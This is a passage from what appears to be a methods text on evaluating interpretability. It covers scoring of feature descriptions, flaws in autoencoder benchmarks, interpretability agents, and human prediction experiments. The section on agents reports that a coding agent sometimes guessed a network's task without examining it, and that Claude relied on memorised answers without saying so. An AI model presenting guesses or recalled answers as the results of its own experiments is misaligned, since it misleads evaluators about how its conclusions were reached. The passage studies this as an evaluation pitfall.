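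Predicting every token is expensive. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced cheaper scores. In detection, the second model reads a passage and answers whether the unit is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, it sees a passage with some tokens marked and answers whether the marked tokens fit the description. A common way to grade these answers is

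balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected),

which is 0.5 for guessing. The cost is now small. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports describing and scoring 540 features for about $50, of which $45 went on the scoring.

### How a vague description gets a high score

The result of a detection test depends heavily on the choice of test passages. Suppose a feature responds to words for bringing something to an end. It responds most strongly in contract clauses about termination, and more weakly in sentences about a train that terminates at a station or a firm that ends a project. The first model is given only the passages with the strongest responses, all from contracts, and describes the feature as "legal text". Three detection tests of this description could give the following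 results.

| Test passages | Active passages accepted | Inactive passages rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 strongest; 10 random inactive | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1.00 |
| 10 from all strengths, 4 of them contracts; 10 random inactive | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.70 |
| The same 10 active; 10 inactive, 5 of them legal text about other matters | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.45 |

The description "words for ending something" would score 1.00 in every row. An evaluator should therefore draw active passages from the full range of activation strengths and include inactive passages that the description might wrongly cover. The study of language-specific features did the first, using 50 active passages spread over ten levels of activation.

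Real features can also have gaps that no simple description captures. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature that is active on 95% of words starting with S but inactive on an arbitrary 5%, because another feature activates on them instead. They call this absorption. The description "words starting with S" would score well for such a feature even though it is wrong about 5% of those words.

### Scores from surface cues, and scores that don't repeat

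Some tests can be passed without reading the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of internal features. The software that built these tests marked an average of 1.9 tokens on active passages and 3.6 on inactive ones. Chen wrote a rule that only counts the marks and rejects any passage with the number used for inactive ones. Over 1,001 test runs on 500 features of GPT-2 small, an early language model, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

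That rule only works if you know how many marks the inactive passages have. A version that uses only the marks still beat the language models on 500 new features, by 0.902 to 0.844. On a small set of runs from a second model, the comparison was inconclusive.

Simulation scores on Neuronpedia's passages have a similar weakness. The site cuts a window of 17 tokens around each peak in activation, so 91.3% of the active passages peak on the ninth token. A rule that ignores the description and always predicts activity only on that token gets an average correlation of 0.732. On a smaller sample, this rule scored 0.720, while the language model Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.386 using the descriptions.

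When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that both kinds of passage had similar marks, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but the score of the one original scorer that Chen could rerun barely changed. This suggests that the language models were not relying on differences in the marks, so published rankings of features and autoencoders may be correct. But a score of 0.84 on the original tests is still weak evidence that a description is good, because a rule that ignores the description scores 0.97.

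Researchers can address this by reporting the best rule of this kind beside every score, cutting passages at random positions, and repeating the test with descriptions shuffled between features. On passages cut at random, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. A score of 0.194 is modest, but the difference is good evidence that the descriptions carried information.

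Scores for individual features are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features in each of two models while varying one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, so 1 is ideal and a value near 0 means the score gives almost no information about the particular feature. When they drew a new random sample of active passages, reliability in the two models was about zero for simulation, 0.18 and 0.07 for detection, and 0.35 and 0.16 for fuzzing. When they reworded the description instead, reliability was between 0.82 and 0.93 for simulation and detection, but still below 0.3 for fuzzing.

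Scores averaged over many features changed little between samples, which hid changes in how individual features ranked. For every score except fuzzing, the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as often as chance would predict. It is therefore worth repeating the test on new passages before picking out a feature because of its score.

### Good scores from random networks

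Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by randomising a network's weights, and the same control works here. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made copies with random parameters. They trained autoencoders on the originals and on the copies, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and had a language model describe and score them.

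In the largest model, the fuzzing results for trained and random networks overlapped, while in the smallest, the random networks did somewhat worse. Heap and colleagues also ran trained networks on noise by giving each word a new random code every time it appeared. Those scores were close to chance, so the procedure does not always produce high scores.

The likely reason is that a random network still processes the same word in much the same way each time. An autoencoder can find a feature for the word "tasks" in it, and a description of that feature predicts its activity very well. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these features still had accurate descriptions. The random networks showed no such trend. Evaluators should run the whole procedure on a randomised copy of the network and report both scores, along with some measure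 of how many different words each feature responds to.

A good score therefore supports only the claim that the description helps a language model predict where the unit is active, in passages like those tested. The feature may not be a result of training, and the network may not use it. The score also does not show that a person understands the model, since no person took part. Even someone who had memorised ten thousand accurate descriptions might be unable to predict the model's next answer, because the descriptions leave out how the features combine. Experiments that show people single units of vision networks, covered in a later section, come closer to testing human understanding.

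### Changing a component and checking the effect

Researchers have to change a component to find out whether a network uses it. The most common method is activation patching, which replaces the component's activity on one input with its activity on another.

In a much-studied example, a language model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers have identified several attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, as "name movers" that copy the right name to the end. To test this account, we can run the model on the same sentence with "Anna" in place of "Mary", then insert a name mover's activity from that run into the original run. If the account is right, "Anna" should become more likely and "Mary" less likely. A head that is active on names but plays no part in the answer should produce no such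 shift. The experimenter should write down the prediction before running the test and do the same with some other heads for comparison.

For a whole circuit, researchers usually keep the circuit intact and replace the activity of everything else. A common measure is

faithfulness = (score with only the circuit intact − score with everything replaced) / (score of the full model − score with everything replaced).

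If the right name's lead is 4 points in the full model, 3 in the circuit alone, and 0 when everything is replaced, faithfulness is 0.75. The complete network always scores 1, so faithfulness is informative only alongside the circuit's size.

Paulo and colleagues applied the same idea to single features. Their intervention score tests whether a description predicts how the model's output changes when the experimenter alters the feature. They found that it could account for some features that the activity-based scores could not, presumably because a feature can clearly affect the output even when the text that triggers it has no clear pattern.

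Causal tests can also mislead. If two heads can each do the same job, disabling either one alone changes nothing, so an experimenter who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters. Setting a component to zero can also put the network in a state it never normally enters, much as greying out pixels does to an image classifier. Patching in activity from a real input reduces this problem, but the combination of old and new activity may still be one that doesn't normally occur.

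### SAEBench and MIB

SAEBench compares autoencoders on eight measures, most of which go beyond descriptions.

| Measure | Test |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Substitute the rebuilt activity for the real activity and see how well the network still predicts text |
| Automated interpretability | Describe features and score the descriptions by detection |
| Sparse probing | Recognise a known concept, such as sentiment, from one feature or a few |
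| Absorption | Look for gaps like the one in the "starts with S" feature |
| RAVEL | Change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving others, such as its language, alone |
| Unlearning | Suppress features to remove some knowledge of biology, and check that other knowledge survives |
| Spurious correlation removal | Remove features so that a classifier of professions stops relying on gender |
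| Targeted probe perturbation | Remove the features for one class and check that recognition of other classes survives |

Karvonen and colleagues used these eight measures to test over 200 autoencoders of seven types. Developers had mostly tried to rebuild a network's activity more accurately with fewer active features, but the tests showed that progress on this goal did not reliably improve results on the other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest small sets of general features inside larger sets, were slightly worse at rebuilding activity but did best on five of the eight.

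Two of those five measures, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, now look unsound. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who also helped build SAEBench, advises against using either. When 500 features were removed, both scores fell as the autoencoder trained, as if training made it worse. Targeted probe perturbation was also very noisy. With 50 features removed, its average score was 0.094, and two single runs had to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful.

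The average description score was much steadier, with a threshold of 0.016 around a mean of 0.839. This fits van der Ben and colleagues' findings on averages and individual features. But the average score still did not separate similar designs well. Chanin trained four close variants of one autoencoder three times each, and only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants with confidence. Four of those seven only measured how well the autoencoder rebuilt the network's activity. A version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable measure overall.

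SAEBench's measures also do little to distinguish normal autoencoders from partly random ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with some parts held at or near random values. These scored 0.87 on descriptions, against 0.90 for normal autoencoders; 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.72; and 0.73 on RAVEL, against 0.72.

The comparison is weaker evidence against autoencoders than these figures suggest. The RAVEL result comes from the least restrictive baseline, in which each direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees from its random start, which left plenty of room for learning. With the directions completely fixed, the RAVEL score dropped to between 0.57 and 0.62. In another baseline, which fixed at random what each feature responds to, only about 30% of features had descriptions scoring above 0.7. Still, barely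 beating the least restrictive baseline does not show that an autoencoder's directions are meaningful, and developers should report all of these baselines.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), uses causal tests throughout. It has two tracks, with four tasks across five language models. One track scores methods for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on MIB, gives the score as the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, which rewards small circuits that preserve the behaviour. The other track scores methods for finding where a network stores a quantity that the task requires. The evaluator changes the quantity at the proposed place and checks whether the output changes as it should.

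On the circuit track, the best methods estimated each component's effect on the output or learned which components could be switched off. On the other track, distributed alignment search did best. It uses examples of the desired effect to learn where the network represents a quantity. The features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons, which is a serious problem for autoencoders because their main claimed advantage is separating a network's activity into meaningful parts. The comparison favours distributed alignment search in one respect, because it was trained to find the specific quantity being tested.

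In the later competition, combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects improved the circuit results, and more flexible, non-linear methods did better at locating quantities. But the more freely a method can transform the activity, the more likely it is to construct the quantity instead of finding where the network represents it. A randomised network would therefore be a useful control here as well.

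Success on small tasks may be weak evidence of success on the strongest models. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes predicting whether a model that has solved an olympiad problem will also solve altered versions of it. In trials, a classifier using the model's internal activity was right 58% of the time, and one using the model's internal confidence signals was right 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

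### Networks whose mechanism is known in advance

Nobody can look up the correct account of a circuit in an ordinary language model. Researchers can get around this by building the network from a program. The compiler Tracr turns short programs into working networks, and InterpBench is a collection of more natural-looking networks trained to follow the same steps. Researchers can then read the correct role of each part from the program.

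In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 84 of these networks, which together have 163 labelled components. One network outputs the running share of tokens that are "x", so the input c, x, a gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. Its first component detects each x, and its second averages the detections. The agent receives some inputs and outputs and a list of the components. For each component, it makes observations, proposes a role, and tests the proposal by intervening. It then assigns each component to one of five general types, describes its specific role, and states what the whole network does.

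Four language models, since overtaken by newer ones, assigned the right type to between 67% and 79% of components. Always choosing the most common type would have been right for 44%. The best model identified the task of 83% of the networks, but no model scored above 0.59 out of 1 for its descriptions of specific roles. The stronger models usually proposed sensible roles but failed more often at testing them, because their experiments were incomplete or their code crashed.

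A correct answer did not show that the agent had examined the network. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their prescribed steps. It identified the task as often as their own system did with the same underlying model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network. An evaluator who wants evidence about mechanisms has to check the agent's experiments as well as its conclusions.

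Rankings from these small networks may not carry over to natural ones. On a ten-component arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight roles correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro only one, although Gemini had the best descriptions in the main test. One circuit is a small sample. Gemini often treated activity that pointed towards the answer as proof that a component caused it, a mistake that causal tests are designed to catch.

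### Judging agents against published human analyses

An easier way to grade an agent is to compare its conclusions with those in published papers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this on six circuits. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 ran experiments on each component and described its role, and a second language model compared the descriptions with the human ones. The agent seemed competitive with the experts, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in a single step. The comparison also did not measure how well the agent designed experiments and revised its ideas.

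The published answers were also not fully reliable. One paper had labelled a component a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues checked the component on 150 ordinary passages and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that correctly rejected the label would have lost marks.

A further problem was that Claude already knew about the "Mary and John" circuit. When asked directly, with no experiments, it listed components of the circuit and their roles. A reader of the test transcripts could easily have missed this, because Claude had not mentioned recognising the task, and its answers were imperfect and mostly avoided the original paper's vocabulary.

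To find out how far the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. The agent's accuracy fell sharply once scrambled data made up more than about 70% of the mixture, so it was using the evidence at least partly. Below that level its accuracy hardly changed, either because the agent remembered the answer or because the real pattern was still visible. Evaluators should ask the agent for the answer before it runs any experiments, scramble the evidence as a control, and prefer unpublished circuits, which the agent is less likely to remember. Khan and colleagues left the "Mary and John" tasks out of their benchmark for this reason.

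Haklay and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no human answers. It tests an agent's claim that two attention heads do the same job by exchanging their weights, which should leave the model's output almost unchanged if the claim is right. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' grouping of heads in GPT-2 small's "Mary and John" circuit scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, and random groupings averaged −0.28. In four of the five tasks they tried, groupings that scored higher tended to agree better with the experts. The measure tests only whether heads belong together, so an agent could group them perfectly and still describe their job wrongly.

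## Testing whether people can predict the model

The scores described so far need no human subjects. The most direct way to involve people is to show them how a model behaves, then ask them to predict what it will do next. Researchers can compare these predictions with the model's actual outputs, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation.

Forward simulation tests whether people have learned how the model behaves in general, while counterfactual simulation tests what they can infer from a single case. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives a simple example of a counterfactual test. A user asks a language model whether dolphins swim, and it answers "yes" and explains that all aquatic animals swim. The user would then expect it to answer "yes" for starfish too. If the model answers "no", the explanation has misled the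 user, even though the first answer was correct.

### The procedure

Suppose the lender in the earlier example wants to know whether feature attributions help loan officers predict its credit model. A forward simulation test could run as follows:

1. Recruit loan officers, or people with similar training. Fix the number of subjects and the analysis before anyone takes part.
2. Explain that the right answer is whatever the model decides, and ask a few questions to check that each person has understood.
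3. Show everyone the same 20 applicants with the model's decisions and no explanations.
4. Ask everyone to predict the model's decisions on 20 new applicants, without telling them which predictions were right.
5. Divide the subjects into two groups at random. Both groups study the first 20 applicants again for the same length of time, but only one group sees the attributions.
6. Take the attributions away and ask everyone to predict the decisions on another 20 new applicants.
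7. Compare the improvement in the two groups.

If E₁ and E₂ are the explanation group's average scores on the two tests, and C₁ and C₂ are the control group's, then

effect = (E₂ − E₁) − (C₂ − C₁).

If the explanation group improves from 62% to 70% and the control group from 62% to 67%, the attributions account for 3 points of the explanation group's 8-point gain. Half of each group should take the two sets of test applicants in the opposite order, in case one set is easier.

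The counterfactual version needs no separate study phase. The subject sees an applicant's file, the model's decision on it and an edited copy of the file, then predicts the model's decision on the copy. In the second round, the explanation group also sees the attributions for the original file.

### The errors that the design prevents

If a model is usually right, people can predict its outputs well just by being good at the task. Hase and Bansal used a network that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 and was right 83% of the time. Someone who knew every person's true income, and nothing about the network, would have predicted 83% of its outputs. They balanced the test inputs so that each of the two outputs appeared equally often and was correct half the time, which brings that person's score down to 50%. In a counterfactual test, people could score well by assuming that the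 output stays the same after an edit to the input, so they made sure that half of the edits changed it.

Balancing a test so that the model is right on half the examples and wrong on the other half makes its mistakes far more common than they are in real use. If subjects correctly predict 80% of the outputs where the model is right and 50% of those where it is wrong, they score 65% on the balanced test. If the model is right 83% of the time in practice, they would predict about 75% of its outputs (0.83 × 80% + 0.17 × 50%), so it helps to report the two rates separately.

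Explanations can also give away the answer, a problem called label leakage. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original proposal, subjects saw an input with its explanation and predicted the output. But many explanations state or strongly imply the output. LIME, for example, approximates the model around one input with a simple linear formula and displays that formula's estimate of the output, so subjects can pass the test by reading the estimate. Hase and Bansal therefore explained only the examples that people studied, and hid those examples during the forward test.

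Some recent experiments still make both mistakes. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants classified 20 texts from each of two datasets without help, then predicted the model's outputs while looking at its explanations. The researchers chose texts on which every method was 80% to 90% accurate, so a participant could do well by classifying the texts correctly or by reading the answer from the explanation.

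The control group separates the effect of the explanation from that of extra practice. Hase and Bansal had no such group, because everyone predicted first without explanations and then with them, on the same inputs. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, criticised this fixed order because people may improve just by repeating the task. They recruited 1,150 people online and assigned different people to each condition. One group saw no explanations, and another saw heatmaps of whatever was visually striking in each picture, regardless of the model. The second group controls for the possibility that any heatmap makes people look harder.

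In one task, a model used the background to distinguish huskies from wolves. By the last session, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 84.1% of the model's outputs, compared with 62.9% for people without explanations and 61.4% for those with uninformative heatmaps. The gain therefore came from what the Grad-CAM heatmaps showed.

Subjects should also have to answer every question. If they can skip the hard ones, an explanation that applies to only a few inputs may look excellent because people answer only when it applies.

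Attention and comprehension checks keep careless answers from hiding a real effect. Experimenters should remove people who fail these checks before assigning groups, as Baer and colleagues did. Otherwise, a group given a difficult explanation may lose more people and end up unusually able. Registering the analysis in advance stops researchers from trying many comparisons and reporting only the one that worked.

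### Reading an explanation and remembering it

Hiding the explanation prevents leakage, but it also makes the test partly a test of memory. Some of Hase and Bansal's subjects found it hard to remember what they had learned from 16 examples.

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) measured how much difference this makes. Their 340 participants predicted how a small neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six attributes. One group used a decision tree that imitated the network, another a list of weights, and a third a mixture of the two. Each person made 40 forward predictions, some with the explanation on screen and some without.

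People predicted 78.7% of the outputs for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine when they could see the tree, but only 63.9% for both from memory. People who used weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view. They did better than the tree group on wine from memory (72.3% to 63.9%), but worse on mushrooms with the explanations in view (65.6% to 78.7%). A test that hid the explanations would therefore have underrated the tree for people who can look at it while predicting.

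Participants can look at an explanation of the whole model during the test without being given the answer, as long as the experimenter hides the model's prediction for the case in question. The test measures whether they can work out that prediction. An explanation of a single output should stay hidden.

The same participants then tried 40 counterfactual tasks of the kind Doshi-Velez and Kim first proposed, in which they had to change the network's output by changing one attribute. On wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with the tree. On mushrooms, success rates did not differ significantly between the explanations. These rates can't be compared directly with the forward scores, where guessing gives 50%.

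Every participant saw some explanation, so the experiment compares trees to weights but does not measure how much either adds to examples alone. Another 300 people, nearly half of those who tried, failed the comprehension screening, so the results describe people who could already read such explanations. A typical user might do worse.

### How many people to recruit

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each of two groups:

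n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ².

Here δ is the smallest gain worth detecting, and σ is the standard deviation of scores among people in the same group. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a gain of size δ if it exists.

With σ = 0.17 and a gain of 10 percentage points, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 0.0289 / 0.01 = 45.3, so each group needs 46 people. Detecting a gain of 5 points requires 182 people per group, because halving the gain quadruples the number. If the outcome is each person's improvement between two tests, σ must be the standard deviation of the improvements.

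Researchers have to guess σ before they collect data, and they can easily guess too low. Baer and colleagues planned with 0.173, but scores in one of their groups had a standard deviation of 0.237. With that value, the formula gives 89 people per group instead of 46.

Asking each person more questions helps only a little. Suppose people average 70% on 20 questions. Luck on individual questions contributes 0.7 × 0.3 / 20 = 0.0105 to the total variance of 0.0289. Doubling the number of questions halves that part and reduces the number of people needed from 46 to 38. The rest of the variance comes from lasting differences between people, and only recruiting more people reduces their effect on the average.

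Researchers also can't treat one person's answers as independent, because a person who has misunderstood the model will get many questions wrong for the same reason. If 50 people answer 20 questions each, then with the figures above, their 1,000 answers give about as much information as 363 independent ones. Researchers who ignored this would report a margin of error about 40% too small and could find effects that don't exist.

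A mixed-effects model deals with the problem by giving each person their own starting level. A common form is

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × explanation + person + question,

where "explanation" is 1 for people who saw one and 0 for the rest, and b is the effect of interest. The "person" term absorbs differences in ability, and the "question" term absorbs differences in difficulty. Without the "question" term, a result may hold only for the particular inputs in the test. Bin Rawshan and colleagues used a model with a term for each participant.

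These numbers make human experiments expensive. Bin Rawshan and colleagues paid each participant £7 for an average of 51 minutes. At that rate, finding a 5-point difference between two groups would cost about £2,500, before fees or staff time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes a move towards language models as substitute subjects because of this expense. A later section examines that move.

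### Hase and Bansal's experiment

Hase and Bansal tested five types of explanation on two neural networks. One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted income from census data. Besides LIME, the explanations were:

- Anchor, which finds a short rule under which the output almost always stays the same;
- a decision-boundary method, which shows small edits that lead to a different output;
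- a prototype method, which shows a known example that the input resembles;
- a composite of all four.

The prototype method is itself a neural network, while the others explain an existing one.

The subjects were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some returned for a second test with new data and a new explanation, bringing the total to 39 tests and 2,166 answers. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples, predicted 16 or 32 new outputs, studied the same examples with explanations, and predicted the same outputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted outputs for edited inputs before and after seeing explanations of the originals.

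The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the 95% margin of error. It shows the same answers twice, grouped first by type of data and then by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
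| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 results are statistically significant: LIME on income data and the prototype method in counterfactual tests. Even if no explanation had any effect, we would expect about one significant result in 20 by chance. These two results are therefore weak evidence, and someone should replicate them before anyone relies on either method.

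The other 18 results don't show that explanations are useless, because with margins of about 10 points, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of five. Some of the ten combinations of data and explanation had only three or four completed tests. But most of the gains were small even though practice should, if anything, have raised the second-round scores.

Individual questions suggest why some explanations didn't help. The network judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and called the film "vibrant with devoid events", and the network judged it negative. Anchor's explanation of the original was the single word "bittersweet", so people couldn't tell from it what the network would do without that word. Only seven of the 13 answers people gave to this question after seeing explanations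 were correct. Automatic edits like this one often produce sentences no reviewer would write, which is another weakness of the test.

Hase and Bansal also asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and the composite received the highest average ratings on both kinds of data, although the composite had no clear effect on accuracy. In the counterfactual tests, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points on film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points on income data. The ratings may be weakly related to how much an explanation helps, but this evidence doesn't justify using them in place of the test.

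### Predicting a language model's answers

When a model can answer almost any question, the result of a counterfactual test depends heavily on how the experimenter changes the input. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict yes-or-no answers from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up question twice, before and after seeing its explanation of the original answer.

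The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The gain in accuracy is small enough to be due to chance or practice, so the volunteers became much more confident even though their predictions improved little or not at all.

The type of follow-up question affected volunteers' accuracy far more than the explanation did. When the researchers changed only a quantity, as in "Do all birds fly?" and "Do some birds fly?", volunteers correctly predicted GPT-4's answer 82% of the time before they saw any explanation. In many easy cases they assumed that GPT-4 would give the same answer to both questions. When the follow-up reversed an assumption in the original question, they were right 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it. A researcher could make people seem good or bad at predicting GPT-4 by choosing one kind of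 question.

Explanations could also distract people. In one case, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous, and replaced a correct prediction with a wrong one.

### Checking an output and choosing an explanation

Two related tasks ask people for a judgement instead of a prediction. In a verification task, they see an explanation and decide whether the output follows from it, or whether the output is correct. In a choice task, they choose between two or more explanations. This task measures preference if people simply choose the explanation they like more, as in Doshi-Velez and Kim's version. Researchers can avoid this by asking a question with a right answer.

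Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, used both tasks in a pilot study with 33 people. They compared explanations from their own bird classifier, which adds up contributions from separate parts of the bird, with those from Grad-CAM and two other part-based classifiers, ProtoViT and PDiscoFormer. Each person answered three questions per method in each task.

In the verification task, participants saw a photograph and an explanation, but not the predicted species, and judged whether the prediction was right. They did best with Grad-CAM, reaching a balanced accuracy of 64.6%, compared with 53.4% for the new classifier and 50% for guessing. Evaluators need to report results for correct and incorrect predictions separately. With PDiscoFormer, for example, participants accepted 77.6% of the correct predictions but rejected only 24.0% of the wrong ones.

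In the choice task, participants saw four explanations of the same photograph, each for a different species, and picked the one they thought belonged to the true species. They were right 43.4% of the time with the new classifier, 40.4% with Grad-CAM, 39.4% with ProtoViT and 25.3% with PDiscoFormer. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Only the difference between the new classifier and PDiscoFormer was statistically significant (p = 0.02, without correction for multiple comparisons).

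Tomczyk and colleagues also report that people could predict the new classifier best, in 51.5% of cases, with ProtoViT next at 46.5%. They counted how often the species a participant chose matched the classifier's prediction, but the instructions had asked for the true species and warned that the model could be wrong. Participants who correctly spotted a mistake were therefore counted as failing to predict the model, so this was not strictly a test of forward simulation. The new classifier, ProtoViT and PDiscoFormer are also different models, and some may be easier to predict than others.

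### Predicting without understanding

People can score well in a simulation test by rote. A loan officer who notices that the credit model refused everyone with two missed payments may predict most of its decisions without knowing how it uses debt or income. Before their main experiment, Bin Rawshan and colleagues listened to 24 students think aloud during similar tasks. Some multiplied and added the weights or traced the tree, but others repeated whatever change they had made last time. The researchers later fitted a model of human reasoning to the main experiment and estimated that about 43% of the counterfactual answers in the tree group came from this habit, which was quick but the least accurate strategy.

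In the 2026 experiment on explanation faithfulness that the next section describes, only about half of the people who predicted most accurately could name the model's rule. Asking subjects to state the rule in their own words is therefore a useful addition to prediction tests, though some people may know a rule and fail to express it.

A high score also doesn't show that a model is simulatable in Lipton's strict sense, where a person can step through every calculation. A language model with seven billion parameters needs roughly seven billion multiplications to produce one token. A person doing one multiplication per second would need more than 220 years, so anyone who predicts the model's output is relying on a much simpler picture of it.

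That picture may be wrong in the cases that matter most. If 5% of the patients in a test of the pneumonia model had asthma, someone who didn't know that the model handles asthma dangerously could still correctly predict its output for all the other patients. Experimenters should deliberately include unusual cases, choose some that differ from the examples people studied, and report the score on the unusual cases separately.

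## Whether computed scores and ratings track human understanding

Prediction tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers would like to replace them with a computed score or a short questionnaire. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted such proxies on condition that someone had first validated them with people. To validate a proxy, a researcher prepares explanations that differ, as far as possible, only in the proxy. Each person sees one version, chosen at random, and the researcher measures how well they perform a task, such as predicting the model's output. If the proxy is good, people shown explanations with higher scores should do better.

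Few researchers have done this for faithfulness. Most have taken existing explanation methods and checked whether the ones with better scores helped people more. This is easier, but the methods also differ in many other ways. Baer and colleagues found three earlier experiments that compared correct explanations with deliberately wrong ones. These experiments measured how well people did a task with an AI's help, so wrong explanations might have affected the results by changing people's trust rather than their understanding. Baer and colleagues therefore varied faithfulness in steps and tested understanding directly.

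### An experiment that varied only faithfulness

Their 200 participants, all with university degrees, looked at jagged curves on unlabelled axes. Each curve was a random walk of 200 points, with a peak or valley 30 points wide added at a random place. A simulated classifier put curves with an added peak in class A and curves with an added valley in class B. The random walk had its own peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people could not easily pick out the added one by eye. A heatmap drawn over the curve marked the added peak or valley.

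The decisions did not come from a trained model, so the researchers knew exactly what the right explanation was. They made the explanation less faithful by shifting the highlighted region sideways until it overlapped the true one by 85%, 70% or 55%, keeping the colours and smoothness the same. Even a perfect heatmap did not reveal the answer, because it marked a place without showing whether the curve rose or fell there.

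Each person saw one level of overlap throughout. They predicted the classifier's decision on 20 practice curves, learning the right answer after each, and then on 20 test curves without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Average accuracy on the test curves was 0.690 with 100% overlap, 0.625 with 85%, 0.544 with 70% and 0.525 with 55%.

### Detecting a drop and ruling one out

When an experiment finds no significant difference between two groups, the difference may be tiny, or the experiment may have been too small to detect it. To tell these cases apart, Baer and colleagues ran two tests on each pair of groups. They used a drop test to check whether accuracy was lower in the group with the less faithful heatmaps. They used a rule-out test (known in statistics as a non-inferiority test) to check whether the data excluded a drop of 10 percentage points or more, equal to two extra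 mistakes in 20 questions.

If d is the less faithful group's average minus the other group's, and SE is the standard error of that difference, the two statistics are

drop test: t = d / SE;

rule-out test: t = (d + 0.10) / SE.

The researchers conclude that there is a drop if the drop statistic is below about −1.66, and they rule out a 10-point drop if the rule-out statistic is above about 1.66. For 100% against 85%, d was −0.066 and SE was about 0.042, so the drop statistic was −1.6 and the rule-out statistic was 0.8. Neither passes its threshold, so the data are consistent with both no drop and a drop of more than 10 points. The table shows all five comparisons.

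| Change in overlap | Drop in accuracy, in points | 95% interval | Drop detected | 10-point drop ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | 6.6 | −1.7 to 14.8 | No | No |
| 100% to 70% | 14.6 | 7.0 to 22.2 | Yes | No |
| 100% to 55% | 16.5 | 9.0 to 24.0 | Yes | No |
| 85% to 70% | 8.1 | 1.9 to 14.2 | Yes | No |
| 70% to 55% | 1.9 | −3.2 to 7.0 | No | Yes |

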